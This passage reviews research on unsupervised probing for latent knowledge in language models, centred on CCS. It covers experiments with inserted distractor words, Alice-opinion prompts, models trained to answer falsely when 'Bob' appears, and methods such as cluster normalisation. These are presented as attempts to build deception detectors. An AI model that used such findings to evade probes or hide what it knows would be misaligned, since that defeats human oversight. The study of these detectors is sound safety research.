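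Marks also repeated the test on a copy of the model whose weights he had shuffled. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or was no higher than 75%, which a probe for "at least one of the two" would also reach. So the effect isn't just a by-product of passing words through a large random network. Another commenter tried a similar test on a different model and reported early results of at most 75%, so the finding may not hold for all models.

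These experiments mostly answer the objection that linear probes can't express the distractors, at least for simple features in a model like LLaMA-2-13B. They don't show that unsupervised training will select those distractors. Marks used labels to find the exclusive-or, and it was weak. "Not" lay along the direction of greatest variance and "Alice" along the third, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth onward. A probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements also worked well on the "Bob" statements, so the exclusive-or wasn't strong enough to spoil it. Discussing his results, Marks wrote that he would feel better about CCS if such directions turned out not to matter for generalisation. The DeepMind side replied that they probably are weak in general, but that a feature such as "true according to Alice" is different because a model has good reason to represent it.

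### How many candidates are there?

Burns addressed this kind of worry in 2022, before either critique appeared. He expected the consistent features that a model represents to be few enough to list and check. His examples for a superhuman model were what humans believe, what an aligned system would say and what a misaligned system would say. The 16 probes in the four-question example don't refute him, because they are mathematical possibilities and he was talking about features that a model actually represents.

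Huben, who published a critique of CCS that December, thought the list would be much longer. GPT models are good at role-play, so a more capable successor might represent hundreds of points of view, including superhuman versions of many political outlooks. These would disagree in complicated ways. Huben acknowledged that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the rest, and wanted an experiment to test this.

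Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. It also has room for them, since models can store more features than their activations have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. They add that the simulated agents need not be human. A misaligned superintelligence would probably have a good model of an aligned one. It might also model an agent just like itself except for being wrong about the point in question, because imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason.

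The number of candidates may matter less than how similar they are. If they disagree on questions that people can answer, checking takes little work, and eight well-chosen answers could in principle pick one candidate out of 256. (Roger's estimate of at least 20 bits was for choosing among directions, many of which may give the same answers.) But checking against what people already know can't separate "true" from "what well-informed people believe", since the two agree on all of those questions. They differ where the model knows more than its supervisors, which is the situation CCS was meant for. Even someone who only wants correct predictions, and doesn't care whose they are, has to choose between the two there.

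This argument is about what models are likely to represent, and there is little direct evidence for it. Farquhar and colleagues tried to show CCS finding the beliefs of other entities by using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. They list several possible explanations, including a bug, a model that was too weak and a false hypothesis. Most of them still gave the hypothesis a 90–95% probability (one gave it 75%), which is high after a failed test.

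Their better-known result, in which probes predicted the stated opinion of a character called Alice, doesn't establish that simulated beliefs were involved either. They acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the answer word, which would be another exclusive-or of two words.

### Does the model have knowledge of its own?

Both sides assume that one of the candidates is the model's own knowledge, but a commenter on the post questioned this for base models, which have learned only to predict text. The commenter argued that training turns such a model into a simulator of the people who wrote the text, so the only views to find are those of simulated people. The closest thing to the model's own view would be a sort of average of human opinion, before the model adjusts it to the context. Further training to play a consistent assistant might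 produce something more like a view of its own. Chinchilla, the main model in the DeepMind experiments, was a base model.

This objection is stronger against talk of a model's beliefs than against the search for latent knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" for whatever in the model's weights makes its predictions consistently successful, and a simulator can have plenty of knowledge in that sense. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a model that only predicts text could still have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may well help it predict text. They regard whether a model has beliefs as a largely empirical question.

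A more recent paper, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), argues that the evidence may not settle what current models believe. It counts a system as having a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. Inferring a belief from an action requires some idea of what the agent wants. Hunger or fear is often a safe guess for an animal, but it is unclear what drives a language model has, if any. A chatbot also does little besides make statements, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no other behaviour to show which statement it believes.

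Context can also change a model's apparent beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that attributing beliefs to current models is difficult at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst, meaning that several attributions might fit the behaviour equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. If belief attributions are underdetermined in this way, CCS would have no correct candidate to find on some questions. Smith and colleagues do expect better evidence from systems that act in the world, such as coding agents, because a system's actions can contradict its statements.

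The DeepMind authors were initially excited about CCS and hoped to build a deception detector with it. By the time they wrote their forum post, they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% confident of the same about unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. These figures come from a poll of five of the six authors.

They named three findings that would substantially change their minds. The first is a demonstration, from a model's internal mechanisms, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the agents it simulates. They think this is moderately plausible. The second is an unsupervised loss whose logic gives a strong reason to expect it to pick out the agent's own knowledge. They tried to devise one and failed. The third is an objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features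 a method has recovered. They see this as close to the main point of their disagreement with Burns and his co-authors. They think the original results are no evidence that CCS had found the model's own knowledge, because a simulated agent that usually agrees with human raters would have produced the same scores.

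## What did the probes learn in experiments, and have later methods done better?

The theorems don't say which feature CCS will find in practice. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on LLaMA 30b, a decoder-only model from Meta, using plain sentences and their negations. "The earth orbits the sun", for instance, formed a pair with "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss but did little better than guessing:

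| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output for plain sentences | Average output for negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

About half of the sentences in each group were true, so a probe for truth should average about 0.5 on both groups. At layers 60 and 56, the probes learned to detect the negation. At layer 52, they learned some other feature unrelated to truth.

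Normalisation is supposed to stop a probe from detecting negation, but these probes were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 units, not linear probes. It gives the statements and their negations the same mean and spread in every coordinate, but a network can still tell the two groups apart by how the coordinates vary together. A linear probe can't separate the groups completely on normalised training data, because one group would then have a higher average score than the other, and normalisation makes those averages equal. Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and settings and always got between 50% and 57% accuracy, but their detailed results don't show that a standard CCS probe learns negation.

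The pairs also differed from those of Burns and colleagues, who mostly attached two answers to the same long prompt. The model may have handled negated sentences badly. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes with labels on plain sentences, the probes scored 81–83% on scientific facts but only 37–41% on negations of such facts. Adding the plain facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to just 53–60%. The experiment is good evidence that a low loss doesn't guarantee accuracy, but weaker evidence about how CCS performs on the pairs it was designed for.

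### Inserted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran more controlled tests, comparing results from modified prompts with those from an ordinary prompt. They used Chinchilla-70B and two encoder-decoder models, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions). They trained CCS, PCA and k-means with 50 random seeds each.

The first test added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a randomly chosen half of the pairs, and "Shed" in the other half. Without the extra words, CCS, PCA and k-means all did well on IMDB film reviews with Chinchilla. With them, accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. The other CCS probes apparently learned neither the inserted word nor the sentiment. The CCS probes differed only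 in their starting values, so chance decided which feature CCS found.

The effect was weaker on DBpedia, where the task is to pick the topic of an encyclopedia text. On Chinchilla, PCA and k-means still found the correct topic, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the inserted word. In that dataset, the correct choice lay along the direction of greatest variance and the inserted word along the direction of second-greatest variance. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to the effect, although some CCS probes still learned the word. On T5-11B, every unsupervised method was close to chance on DBpedia. A probe trained with labels could solve the task, so the information was present but apparently not prominent enough for the unsupervised methods to find.

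Farquhar and colleagues note in their forum post that, even without a deliberately added word like "Banana", real questions may contain patterns that nobody has noticed, such as always beginning with either "What" or "Why".

Farquhar and colleagues' second test used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it gave her opinion, randomly "positive" or "negative", and ended with "What do you think? I think it is" and the answer word. On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's sentiment badly at every layer they tried. The effect was clear in Chinchilla and T5-11B after one statement of her opinion, but in T5-FLAN-XXL only after several, such as "She says it's clearly positive".

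The probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer word, but either way they missed the sentiment of the review.

The third test did not state Alice's opinion. The prompt gave three worked examples in which she chose the topic of a text from two options. She classified an album correctly, then twice refused to choose "Company". The prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who always gave the wrong answer when the text was about a company. The contrast pair then completed a fourth example. Half of the texts were about companies. For these, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers, though the same probes did well on the other topics.

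PCA and k-means were mostly unaffected by this prompt and classified the company texts correctly. Farquhar and colleagues still consider them vulnerable, because the activations formed separate clusters for company and non-company texts. Probes trained on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate with either version of the prompt. On T5-11B, CCS scored only about 60% on the non-company texts even with the ordinary prompt, so the results for that model reveal little about Alice's influence.

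Even the probes that followed Alice may not have found her beliefs. According to the prompt, she avoids the word "Company" even though the text is about one, so her wrong answers are deliberate. The texts also end with a claim about what Alice says, such as 'Alice says "Choice 1"', so a probe that predicts her wrong answers could be correctly judging whether that claim is true.

### The choice of prompt

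Farquhar and colleagues also compared three prompts without distractors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and a possible answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "professor" prompt first said that a Professor Smith had instructions to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "literal" prompt kept the instructions but left out the professor.

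On Chinchilla, both longer prompts gave higher accuracy than the default, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and most results on T5-11B were at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't depend on an instruction to read questions literally, and that there is no principled way to choose the prompt. One could choose the most accurate prompt, but measuring accuracy requires labels.

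In a later experiment, reported in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) used similar prompts with Mistral-7B, a decoder-only model, on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims. Probes trained with labels scored 81% with all three prompts. PCA scored 66% with the default prompt and 79% with the other two, while CCS scored 66% with the default prompt, 73% with the literal prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. The information seems to have been equally available each time, but the unsupervised methods found it less easily with the default prompt. This counts against the possible reply that the instructions change what the model computes and so make truth easier for any probe to find.

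### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues mainly aimed to remove distractors before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each contrast pair and clusters the averages. It then normalises the activations for the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each cluster.

This can work because it removes the coordinate for whether the inserted word and the answer word match, which ordinary normalisation leaves unchanged. Within the "Banana" cluster, that coordinate is 1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" text. Subtracting the cluster's own mean for each type of text turns both values into 0, and the same happens in the "Shed" cluster.

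The clustering uses the average of each pair's two halves so that it doesn't remove truth along with the distractor. If the true half has the value 1 on some coordinate and the false half has −1, their average is 0 whichever answer is correct. The inserted word is the same in both halves, so averaging preserves it and it can define a cluster.

Laurito and colleagues trained 50 probes per experiment and reported these average accuracies on Mistral-7B:

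| Test | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| CommonClaim, default prompt | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| CommonClaim, default prompt | PCA | 66% | 66% | 81% |

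These are large gains on the random words, and the method also helped on five other models. Laurito and colleagues applied only ordinary normalisation to the test data, so the gains come from finding a better direction. But PCA barely improved when Alice gave her opinion, and cluster normalisation didn't reduce sensitivity to the prompt. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge.

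The method also needs the average of a pair to contain no information about which answer is correct. This condition could fail if questions on one topic mostly have the answer "Yes" and form their own cluster. Normalising that cluster would then remove much of the information about truth, as normalising an unbalanced dataset does.

The same experiments suggest that CCS is less easily distracted than the DeepMind results implied. On Mistral-7B with ordinary normalisation, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, even though most did badly on the reviews. Her opinion distracted probes more often on other models, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had found. Laurito and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the anti-capitalist result on any of three models. CCS was accurate on all three with either kind of normalisation. They didn't test Chinchilla, so the original result may depend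 on the model.

### Models trained to make mistakes

If CCS found only the most prominent feature, one might expect it to fail on a model trained to give wrong answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training a copy of each of eight models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. The copies learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a false rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 12 + 34 = 46 and accepts 12 + 34 = 56.

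The most demanding test trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then expressed each result as a share of the gap between two reference points:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

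The floor was an average AUROC of 0.53, from probes that had learned Bob's answers. The ceiling was 0.87, from probes trained with correct labels on Alice's questions. CCS and PCA each recovered 54% of the gap between the two, reaching an AUROC of about 0.71. The best probe trained with labels recovered 75%.

On questions harder than any in their training set, CCS and PCA thus tracked truth to a useful extent when the model's output did not. They also rarely switched to predicting the model's output, whereas probes trained with labels sometimes did in later layers. Of these experiments, this is the best evidence that CCS can find something more stable than the answer the model is about to give. CCS did about as well when Mallen and colleagues retrained all of a model's weights, so the result wasn't due to the light fine-tuning used in the main experiments.

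But the success depended on a carefully chosen training set, with only easy questions in a context where the model was truthful. When Mallen and colleagues trained on all the questions, including Bob's, the share recovered fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and from 54% to 36% for PCA. The difference between Alice's and Bob's prompts may have become a distractor, like "Banana" and "Shed". The advantage of CCS was supposed to be that it could use unlabelled questions that people can't answer, but here using them made the results worse. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". They see more promise in a way of training with labels that keeps the tendency to ignore whose answer the model is giving.

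Prompt wording mattered here too. On Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when each task used a single template. With a mixture of at least ten templates per task, it recovered none, while the best method that used labels fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back up to 52%. The question may have made truth more prominent, although the shared format could also have helped.

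### Tests on more realistic data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Callum Canavan and colleagues tested whether these problems also affect newer methods and less artificial datasets. They compared CCS and PCA with prompting methods, including one that repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples. They also tried easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe with labels on an easy task, in this case comparing the size of numbers, and applies it to a harder one. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder-only model without further training as an assistant.

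In one set of tests, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it was the most prominent of these features. If so, adding an irrelevant feature does little harm unless the model represents it strongly.

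They also used political statements already labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method tracked leaning better than accuracy. When it asked about accuracy, almost every method still tracked leaning better. The exceptions were combinations of many PCA directions. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness. These results are more worrying than the "Banana" result, because nobody inserted the distractors and the prompt stated which property to look for. Even probes trained with labels on the easy task failed in this way, so the problem isn't specific to CCS.

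The second group of tests used unbalanced training sets. CCS and PCA got much worse when every mathematical solution in the training data was correct, as the analysis of normalisation predicts. But they did as well as usual or better when every solution was incorrect, which the analysis doesn't predict. A more practical task was to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. No method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the probe trained on number comparisons instead of this data. That probe reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

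A third test mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the politics. Some methods ranked correct mathematical solutions well above incorrect ones, but all were about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics. CCS largely separated the examples by dataset, although Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was unrealistic and made this easy.

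They tried two main remedies. One combined the scores of many random probes or PCA directions, in the hope that some would capture truth even if it wasn't the most prominent feature. The other added the CCS loss to a loss computed from labels on the easy task, so that the labels would help rule out irrelevant features. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA when the prompt included the professor's opinion. For unbalanced data, Canavan and colleagues suggest using the model's direct answers as rough labels to rebalance the training set, but they warn that prominent distractors and unanswerable questions could make those labels unreliable too.
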